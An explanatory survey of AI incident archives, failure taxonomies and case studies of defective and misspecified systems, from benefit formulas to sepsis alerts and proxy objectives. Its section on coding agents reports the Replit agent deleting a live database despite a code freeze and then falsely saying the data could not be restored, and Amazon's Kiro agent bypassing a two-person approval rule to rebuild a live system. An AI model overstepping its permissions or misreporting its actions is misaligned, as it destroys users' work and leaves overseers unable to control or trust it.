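Wang and colleagues focused less on where a fault originated than on what the people around an agent could do about it. They started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. Searching these by product name, by the archives' "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 with no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

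The search missed an estimated 230 incidents, or roughly one in four of the relevant ones. This estimate comes from a random sample of 280 records the researchers had passed over, of which 23 belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the categories.

They also coded each incident for autonomy. At low autonomy the user takes part in each of the agent's steps, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242, and the coders agreed closely on these ratings (κ = 0.95). In the table, the first five failure modes arise while the agent is working, the next four after something has gone wrong, and the last three over repeated use. An incident can have several modes.

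| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
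| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
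| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
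| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 54 | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues argue that how an agent fails depends heavily on how it is set up, and less on the model inside it. One agent, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen. With permission only to report, it would have returned a list. A better model may therefore not prevent the next failure. This puts more responsibility on deployers, who decide when the agent must ask before acting and whether its actions can be reversed.

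The egg example makes the argument plausible, but the incidents are an imperfect test of it because nobody ran the same model on the same task under two configurations. The study covers a decade, and most of the high-autonomy incidents come from its later years, so differences between low and high autonomy may partly be differences between old and new products. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but the researchers accept that their method may partly explain this. Most cases were low-autonomy when they drew up the modes, and a collection with more cases involving autonomous agents might have led them to different ones.

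The 12 modes do not separate defects from misspecified objectives. If the triage tool were an agent, someone classifying its failures would put both the missing sepsis code and the cost target under "failure goes undetected". The scheme would be more useful to a hospital before it bought the tool, when it could ask what its nurses would be able to see, stop and undo in each mode.

The category closest to skill loss is "Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", which covers 54 of the 695 incidents (about 8 per cent), though most of the 54 concern something else. In the 49 that occurred at low autonomy, users usually came to rely on the agent by confiding in it or consulting it, and their reliance grew as it replaced people they might otherwise have turned to. The researchers' main example at high autonomy is a driver who kept his hands off the wheel while his car steered itself. He had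 become complacent and stopped supervising the car, but the case is not evidence that he had forgotten how to drive. Wang and colleagues say only that such reliance may weaken people's competence.

### Goals, causes and consequences

Hoffmann's label "AI failures" can hide a bad objective because it describes what the system produced, not what its builders intended. Pittaras and McGregor record the two separately in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Their scheme has three linked lists: the system's goals, the methods and technologies behind it, and the technical causes of its failure.

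News reports nearly always include the system's goal, sometimes its method, and rarely the cause of the failure. An annotator therefore starts with the goal and uses it to infer the method and cause. In one example, Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal is translation, so the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and asks experts how such systems work and where they tend to go wrong. Their answers suggest that the method was a neural network and that the causes were limited training data and a bias in that data. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the passages that support it.

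In the first trial, on 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only "potential". Each incident had 3.8 technical causes on average, so the result is closer to a list of possible causes than a diagnosis. The method also risks circularity. If an early annotator wrongly blames training data for a bad translation, the next annotator will find that label when looking for precedents and may repeat it. Pittaras and McGregor sensibly treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that a system is hard to diagnose, but they don't report how much the annotators disagreed.

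Recording the goal separately is of limited help with misspecified objectives, because the goals are broad tasks such as "translation" and "face recognition". For the triage tool, an annotator would probably write "patient prioritisation", which is what everyone at the hospital believed it was for. The mistake was using cost as a proxy for need, a choice that falls between the goal and the technology. An annotator could record that choice as a technical cause, but only if somebody had told a reporter what the tool predicted. The scheme so far includes only technical causes, not human ones, although Pittaras and McGregor planned to bring in human factors specialists later.

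The AIAAIC repository's own classification leaves causes aside and sorts incidents by the damage done. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, wanted something that the public, journalists and campaigners could use. It has nine types of harm:

- *Autonomy*: losing the ability or right to make decisions or control one's identity and work.
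- *Physical*: injury to people or damage to property.
- *Psychological*: damage to emotional or mental health.
- *Reputational*: damage to the name of a person or organisation.
- *Financial and business*: loss of money, or harm to how a business operates.
- *Human rights and civil liberties*: loss of fundamental rights and freedoms.
- *Societal and cultural*: harm to the functioning of communities and societies.
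- *Political and economic*: manipulation of political beliefs or damage to political institutions and public services.
- *Environmental*: damage to the environment.

These divide into 69 specific harms, two of which are close to skill loss. "Over-reliance" is a psychological harm, and its definition mentions complacency and a lack of critical thinking. "Loss of creativity/critical thinking" is a societal harm that includes the deterioration of problem-solving skills. An annotator could use these categories to record that the triage nurses had lost their skill, which most of the other schemes don't allow. As in Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, however, the record would not link that loss to the death during the outage.

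More than 25 volunteers drafted the classification from earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and their knowledge of the repository. They then tested the draft on 39 incidents, making over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds between February and April 2024. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many annotators, and from week to week they revised the definitions that people had read differently. Abercrombie and colleagues do not publish the alpha values, so readers cannot tell how much agreement improved. They also had not tested the classification with anyone outside the group, which is a significant gap because the tool is meant for the general public.

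### What the archives miss

An incident enters either archive only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and makes it public, usually through a journalist. Hoffmann notes that this favours events that attract attention or fit a current debate, and so suspects that integration harm is underrepresented. Wang and colleagues expect their incidents to lean towards severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Errors that an organisation catches internally rarely appear. A chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be recorded than a hospital tool that delays the same kind of patient by an hour every day.

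The archives also differ in which incidents they include. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both. Neither archive records how autonomously a system was running, whether a person had to approve its actions, or whether anyone could reverse the result. Analysts have to look for these details in news stories, which may not include them.

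Gradual harms are also harder to capture in incident reports. If nurses in 100 emergency departments lost the ability to triage unaided, perhaps ten of those departments would have a long system outage within the year, a patient would die in two of them, and in one a reporter would ask when the nurses last practised. The archive would gain one entry for 100 cases of skill loss. There are many more chances to notice a missing sepsis code, because it can harm any patient who arrives with sepsis.

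Hoffmann's study leaves out harms that rarely show up as individual incidents, and she names the effect of overreliance on education as one of them. Her definition of misuse also covers only malicious use, so it excludes never-skilling, as when students have an AI do their homework and learn less. Abercrombie and colleagues include lost skills in their classification, but their annotators may call a harm "actual" only when a source explicitly states that it happened. Reporters seldom have test results from before and after a machine was introduced, so most skill loss would count as "potential" at best.

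Researchers could make up for some of this by studying skill loss directly, but those in technical AI safety have mostly not done so. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, over 2,000 dealt with AI safety and only 10 with threats to users' cognitive and mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Major developers similarly neglected these threats in the documents they publish about their models.

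A keyword search will miss papers that discuss the problem in other words, and doctors and human-factors researchers who study skill loss usually publish elsewhere. The count is good evidence about the priorities of people who build and test AI models, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole. Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanations, which they admit rest largely on their own perception, include regulation, commercial incentives and industry's influence on academic research. They also suggest that some threats are easier to identify than others. A tester can spot an offensive sentence in a single reply, but lost skill shows only over many conversations. If they are right, skill loss is missing from the research for much the same reason it is missing from the archives.

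Experts can judge risks that have not made the news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 types of risk from the MIT repository, including overreliance and the loss of human agency. They considered five others most severe if current practices continued: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive pressure between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

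Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 5 per cent for all 24 risks, and above 10 per cent for only five. Overreliance and loss of agency were not among those five, so the experts put each between 5 and 10 per cent. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to a whole civilisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

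The study's time frame may also have lowered the ratings for skill loss. The experts rated harm up to late 2030, and a doctor who starts training with an AI assistant today may not have to work without one until well after that.

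## Faulty construction: evidence from investigations and lawsuits

Defects enter a system mainly through the task its makers set, the data, the code, the testing, and the configuration, including the permissions the system runs with.

### Kinds of malfunction

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that scholars, journalists and policymakers often debate whether an AI system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They analysed a set of case studies, all of failures that had already become public, and sorted the causes into four groups:

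- *Impossible tasks*: no system could do the job, either because the link it relies on does not exist or because the builders have no practical way to find it.
- *Engineering failures*: the builders choose a bad design, carry out a good design wrongly or leave out a safety feature.
- *Post-deployment failures*: the system meets conditions it cannot handle, someone attacks it, or it interacts with its surroundings in ways nobody expected.
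- *Communication failures*: the seller overstates, falsifies or misrepresents what the system can do.

The groups often overlap. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which applies them to general-purpose AI, argues that many failures in the last three groups may begin with a misunderstanding of what a model can do. A hospital that believes an exaggerated sales pitch may use the software on patients the software cannot assess.

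Poor testing seldom creates faults, but it lets faults of every kind reach the public, so it has no group of its own. Excessive permissions fit best under missing safety features, although they can also cause unexpected interactions.

### The task: scoring job candidates' faces

HireVue, an American company, sold software that scored job candidates' words, voices and facial movements in video interviews to predict how well they would do the job. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2019 that more than 100 employers had used it on over a million people.

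Scoring job candidates' facial movements is useful only if those movements help predict job performance. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists programs that claim to read intelligence or personality from a face among the demonstrably invalid uses of AI. In November 2019 a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, though it continued to score what candidates said. It said its own research had found that, for most jobs, the visual score correlated far less with performance than the rest of the assessment did.

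The correlation was weak but not zero, so the case doesn't prove that the task is impossible. It does show why ordinary debugging doesn't catch this kind of defect, since the software could measure every raised eyebrow correctly and still be little help to an employer. No one outside the company knows how many candidates lost a job because of the facial score.

Some tasks are possible but badly stated. MITRE gives the example of Uber's self-driving test car, which its developers had programmed to recognise pedestrians only in or near a crosswalk.

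### The data: Idaho's care budgets

Idaho built its own tool to estimate the cost of caring for people with severe disabilities and to set their budgets. When the state introduced a new formula in about 2011, many budgets fell sharply, some by as much as 42 per cent. Officials did not tell people who asked how their budgets had been calculated, because they treated the formula as a trade secret.

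The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012 on behalf of a group it estimated at about 4,000 people. The lawsuit forced the state to reveal how it had built the tool. The developers had started with badly flawed records, discarded most of them and fitted the formula to the rest.

Discarding bad records is safe only if the people in them resemble the people who remain. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive care. Of these, 800 need $20,000 a year and 200 need $70,000, an average of $30,000. People with complicated needs have longer files, which contain more mistakes, so a clean-up removes nine-tenths of the files in the $70,000 group and half of those in the $20,000 group. The 420 files left average about $22,400, and a budget based on them would be about a quarter too low, although every remaining record is accurate. A developer who doesn't compare the discarded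 files with the rest cannot rule out this kind of error.

Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the families, told a US Senate committee that Idaho had never validated the tool's inputs and that even its creators could not explain some of its results. He spoke for one side, but a federal court had agreed with his clients that the system was unconstitutional. Idaho promised a better tool, but when Eppink testified more than seven years after the ruling, the two sides were still in court over the system's secrecy.

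Data can also be wrong for only one person. MITRE describes a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation who was denied parole after someone entered incorrect data into COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Correcting his file would have fixed his score, whereas no claimant in Idaho could have fixed the problem by correcting a form, because the fault was in the records used to build the formula.

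### The code: home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people at home under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses decided how many hours of care each person needed until January 2016, when the state began using a formula instead. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said federal officials had approved its new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The state also argued that the old method had allowed favouritism.

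The formula was closer to a flowchart than a system that learns from data, and it fitted on about 20 printed pages. An assessor interviewed the person and typed in the answers. About 60 of the answers determined the person's category, and each category came with a number of hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, wash and eat, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. Assessors could not tell people why their hours had changed.

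Two errors by the software vendor caused some of the cuts. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them.

Testing found neither fault. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued in federal court in 2016 and questioned Brant Fries, the professor who led the formula's design. He asked Fries to work out one plaintiff's category by hand from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours. The agency and its vendor had missed this fault through months of complaints.

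Summaries of the case give different figures for its scale. The Markup (2020) wrote that the two faults together lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Hoffmann blames both faults for incorrect calculations affecting more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries, but that figure comes from a report that Fries wrote for the state and covers only people who lost out through the diabetes omission. About 8,000 people were on the programme (Associated Press, 2018), so 19 per cent is roughly 1,500 people. The hundreds affected by the cerebral palsy error are a separate count, and some people may belong to both. Hoffmann's source is an entry in the AI Incident Database that rests on two reports, so the error shows how details can be lost as a case passes from reporters to archives to analysts.

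Correcting the faults took longer than finding them. In internal emails, Arkansas officials discussed whether people who had not appealed their cuts had given up the right to challenge them. One official then argued that the state should compensate those people. It isn't clear that the state ever started counting diabetes under this formula.

In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted the rule, because the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The ruling did not depend on either coding fault. The proof of a bug came from an admission in a separate federal case. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's own account of the campaign, adds that state legislators later told the agency to get rid of the system.

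### The testing: Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic patient records to a large share of American hospitals. Its sepsis model reads those records, gives each inpatient a score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The alert is meant to warn staff early, because delaying antibiotics makes sepsis more dangerous. Epic developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

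Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Wong and colleagues checked the claim at the University of Michigan's hospital system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used national surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes to identify sepsis cases among 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, then looked at the scores the model had given beforehand. The model's AUC was 0.63.

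At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and about one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. Doctors had often spotted the problem already, and the model picked out only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

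When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to what Epic had advertised. The model was much better at recognising sepsis that had already begun than at predicting it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictive accuracy may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection. A test that doesn't control for timing will count such cases as successful predictions.

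Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about the threshold, which a hospital can adjust to trade missed cases against false alarms, but it is less convincing about the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to the health news site *STAT*. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the original version in 2024 on the records of about 77,000 patients. Over a whole hospital stay, the model gave the sicker patient the higher score 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 62 per cent when the model used only information from before patients met the criteria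 for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when it used only information from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

A model that predicts poorly may still help if staff use it well. In a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) at a hospital in Cleveland, emergency staff and pharmacists who could see the Epic alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3 hours for patients whose alerts stayed hidden. The trial had about 600 patients and tested a routine in which a pharmacist responded to each alert, so it is weak evidence about hospitals that only turned the alerts on. It is still evidence against calling the model worthless. Wong and colleagues found the narrower defect that hospitals had bought the model as an early warning, although its developer had not shown that its alerts came early.

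Nobody has worked out how many patients the model harmed. A missed case causes harm only if staff relied on the alert or would otherwise have looked sooner, and the Michigan records could not show whether either was true.

### The permissions: two coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that uses a language model to write software and run commands. The permissions on its account limit the damage it can do.

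In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a network for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Although he had declared a *code freeze*, an instruction to change nothing, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

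Wang and colleagues quote the agent's admission that it had deleted the database "without permission". A language model's explanation of its behaviour is generated text that can be false, as the agent's statement about recovery was, and should not be mistaken for the findings of an investigation. The admission is also technically wrong. Lemkin's freeze forbade the deletion, but he had imposed it only through instructions in the conversation, and the agent's account still had full permission to delete the database.

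Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent could plan without touching any code. The separate databases and the planning mode limit what a mistaken agent can change, and the restoration tools make a mistake easier to undo, but none of these changes requires the model to obey instructions more reliably.

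Amazon disputed who was at fault in an incident at its cloud business. In December 2025, engineers there used Kiro, an agent that Amazon also sells to customers, to fix a problem in a live system. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The *Financial Times*, which first reported the incident in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, said the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

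Amazon blamed the outage on user error, not AI error. The company said the engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless someone configures it otherwise. Amazon also said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to review their spending, in a single region, and prompted no customer enquiries. The company afterwards made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

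The two accounts disagree more about what caused the outage than about what happened. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, whether a person or the agent attempted it, and an agent with better judgement would have made a smaller repair even with broad permissions. Either change would probably have prevented the outage, so Amazon is right that access control was a cause, but its argument that this clears the agent is unconvincing. Amazon also has an interest in protecting its product, and the newspaper relied on anonymous sources.

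Even if the agent made a poor decision, permissions are the better place to start. An engineer can check before deployment whether an account can delete a live system, but has no comparable way to establish that an agent will never decide to delete one.

### What one case can prove

Lawsuits and internal investigations can reveal how a fault led to harm, which outsiders would otherwise never see. In Arkansas, the wrong version of a formula left out a condition, which led to a lower category and fewer hours of care. Lawyers could confirm this by running one person's answers through the correct version and comparing the results. A count of newspaper reports, however large, cannot provide that kind of evidence.

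We cannot infer from this chain of events how often such faults occur. A fault reaches court only if the people it hurts suspect one, find a lawyer and resist pressure to settle. Of 196 people who at one stage appealed to the Arkansas agency against their cuts, nine won, mostly with a lawyer arguing procedural points. The low number of successful appeals would have suggested that the formula was nearly always right. Nearly half of US states use tools from the same family, and we cannot determine from the Arkansas evidence how many of those contain coding errors.

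Secrecy and a lack of testing make the sample even less representative. MITRE notes that vendors usually keep their training and validation methods private unless the contract requires otherwise, and that some agencies have handed over all their data without holding any back to test the product. Both practices make it less likely that anyone will find a defect, so an agency that never tests a tool may have fewer recorded defects than one that does.

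There is other evidence that coding faults in benefit systems are not rare. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system in the mid-2000s, causing it to deny Medicaid to some pregnant women. The evidence still comes from only a handful of states where someone investigated. The number of systems to investigate is growing. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes states turning to AI as stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks add to their workload.

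Hoffmann concludes more modestly that such failures show either that the available testing methods are not good enough or that developers and deployers are not using them. The cases here mostly support the second explanation. A hand-worked example exposed the Arkansas fault, hospitals already had the records that Wong and colleagues used, and Idaho's developers knew how much of their data they had discarded.

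### Whether "defect" is only hindsight

A sceptic might object that people call a system defective only after it has hurt someone, so "defective" just means "bad outcome" with blame added. The objection has some force, because people usually look for defects only after harm has occurred.

A claim of defect requires a stated intention, preferably one recorded before anything went wrong, and evidence that the system failed to meet it. Harm is neither sufficient nor necessary. The cerebral palsy error, for example, would have been a defect on the day the vendor installed it, before the first assessment. The vendor's president later called it "an error on our part", and nobody has argued that the state wanted people with the condition to get the wrong number of hours.

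Lemkin's freeze also meets the standard, since he gave the instruction before the agent broke it. So does Amazon's two-person rule, whichever side one takes in the dispute over Kiro. Epic's case depends on how precisely one states the intention. Its model did fairly well at recognising sepsis at some point during a hospital stay, but not at warning doctors before they knew. Epic sold it to give that early warning, so that is the fair purpose to judge it by.

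The diabetes omission is the hardest to settle. Fries denied that it was an error and called the choice between the two versions marginal, though his report found that the version that counted diabetes matched Arkansas slightly better. New York uses the version without it, and the vendor said it had believed it was doing the right thing. The omission was a defect in Arkansas if the state meant to adopt the other version, which its admission in court supports, but the same code is not a defect in New York if that state chose it knowingly.

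Requiring a stated intention also keeps the label from being applied too widely. De Liban estimates that about 4,000 people on the Arkansas programme faced cuts, typically of 20 to 50 per cent. This is the plaintiffs' figure. Officials said that many others gained hours, and neither they nor their critics produced full data. But if he is roughly right, the two faults cannot explain all the cuts. Even if the 1,500 or so people affected by the diabetes omission did not overlap with the hundreds affected by the cerebral palsy error, well over a thousand others lost hours because of a formula that was working as the state had approved it. The formula set the proportions between categories, and state officials decided how many hours each category would receive. According to Axios, De Liban found during the litigation that they had not projected how large the cuts would be. Correct code would have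 given those people the same reduced hours, and their complaint was with what the state intended the formula to do.

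## Misspecified objectives: evidence from audits and company disclosures

To find a misspecified objective, someone has to compare the number a system maximises with a separate measure of what its makers wanted. The makers may never have taken that second measurement.

### How a proxy goes wrong

Suppose a developer cares about how good a chatbot's advice is. Call this V. It is slow and expensive to measure, so the developer picks whichever version of the chatbot gets the most thumbs-up ratings from users. That rating is the proxy, U. If both are on the same scale, the difference between them is an error, E, and for any option x:

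U(x) = V(x) + E(x)

An option can score highest on U because its V is high or because its E is high, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone. The more options the developer tries, the more likely one of them has a very large E.

In this invented example, the developer compares four versions.

| Version | Good advice, V (%) | Thumbs-up, U (%) | Error, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60 | 55 | −5 |
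| Plain | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Warm | 72 | 75 | +3 |
| Flattering | 50 | 85 | +35 |

The developer releases the flattering version, which gives the worst advice of the four. If the developer had had only the other three to choose from, the ratings would have ranked them correctly and looked like an excellent measure. A proxy's success with ordinary options is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with an unusual one.

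There is a limit to the damage. Let x_U be the option with the highest U and x_V the option with the highest V. Since U(x_U) is at least as large as U(x_V), replacing U with V + E on both sides and rearranging gives:

V(x_V) − V(x_U) ≤ E(x_U) − E(x_V)

The left side is what the developer loses by trusting the proxy, here 72 − 50 = 22 points. The right side is the difference in error between the two options, here 35 − 3 = 32 points. Errors do harm only when they favour some options over others. If users overrated all four versions by the same amount, however large, the developer would still choose the right one.

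A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

The cost target in the triage example has a real counterpart in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, American health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

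The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th. The stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' total medical spending. It did not use race as an input.

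Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Their main measure of need was the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's records. If the score treated both groups alike, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here E[ ] means the average, H is health and R is the risk score. The two averages differed. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

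By contrast, the same test on cost showed little difference between the groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do, and a check of its accuracy would have found little wrong. The problem was the relation between cost and need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggested causes other than lack of coverage, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients.

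The researchers simulated how much this affected selection. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could have known in advance, so it does not show what repairing the algorithm would achieve. A separate experiment is a better guide to what a repair might achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest.

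| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the model still identified people who were expensive to treat. The choice of target affected who got help far more than it affected any conventional measure of accuracy.

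Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret this as a small correction by doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83 in their own significance test).

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the algorithm's data and training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this only on existing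 records and were still working towards a version for hospitals when the paper came out.

The developer's response is good evidence that the objective was misspecified rather than one it endorsed. Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since care management is partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry did the same. But the programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on services such as primary care.

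The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the count probably understates need among those with poor access to care. If that applied to Black patients in this hospital, the true gap was larger than the audit found.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook began using a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to rank posts in its News Feed, the personalised stream users see when they open the site. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, and that he expected time spent on the site to fall.

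*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, reported how many points Facebook gave each kind of interaction. A like earned 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text, earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with more substance earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

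Two invented posts, a friend's photograph of a puppy and an insult to a political party's voters, illustrate the effect these weights can have.

| | Puppy photograph | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 40 |
| "Love" reactions | 10 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 3 | 15 |
| **Score at 1 point each** | **213** | **85** |
| **Score at 1, 5 and 30 points** | **340** | **640** |

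The photograph has more than twice as many interactions as the insult but a little over half the points. Adjusting for friendship would probably help the photograph. Most of the insult's lead comes from its 15 comments, which add 450 points even if they are all part of a quarrel, because the formula could not distinguish a quarrel from a conversation.

Reactions were ambiguous too. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* article based on similar documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) noted that Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked. Users who took his advice would have been shown more of what they disliked.

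Facebook had chosen its weights with some care. According to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, the company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But a survey of how people interact under existing rules can't show how publishers will behave when the rules change.

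Publishers soon adapted to the ranking change. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from people in politics. In April 2019 the researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

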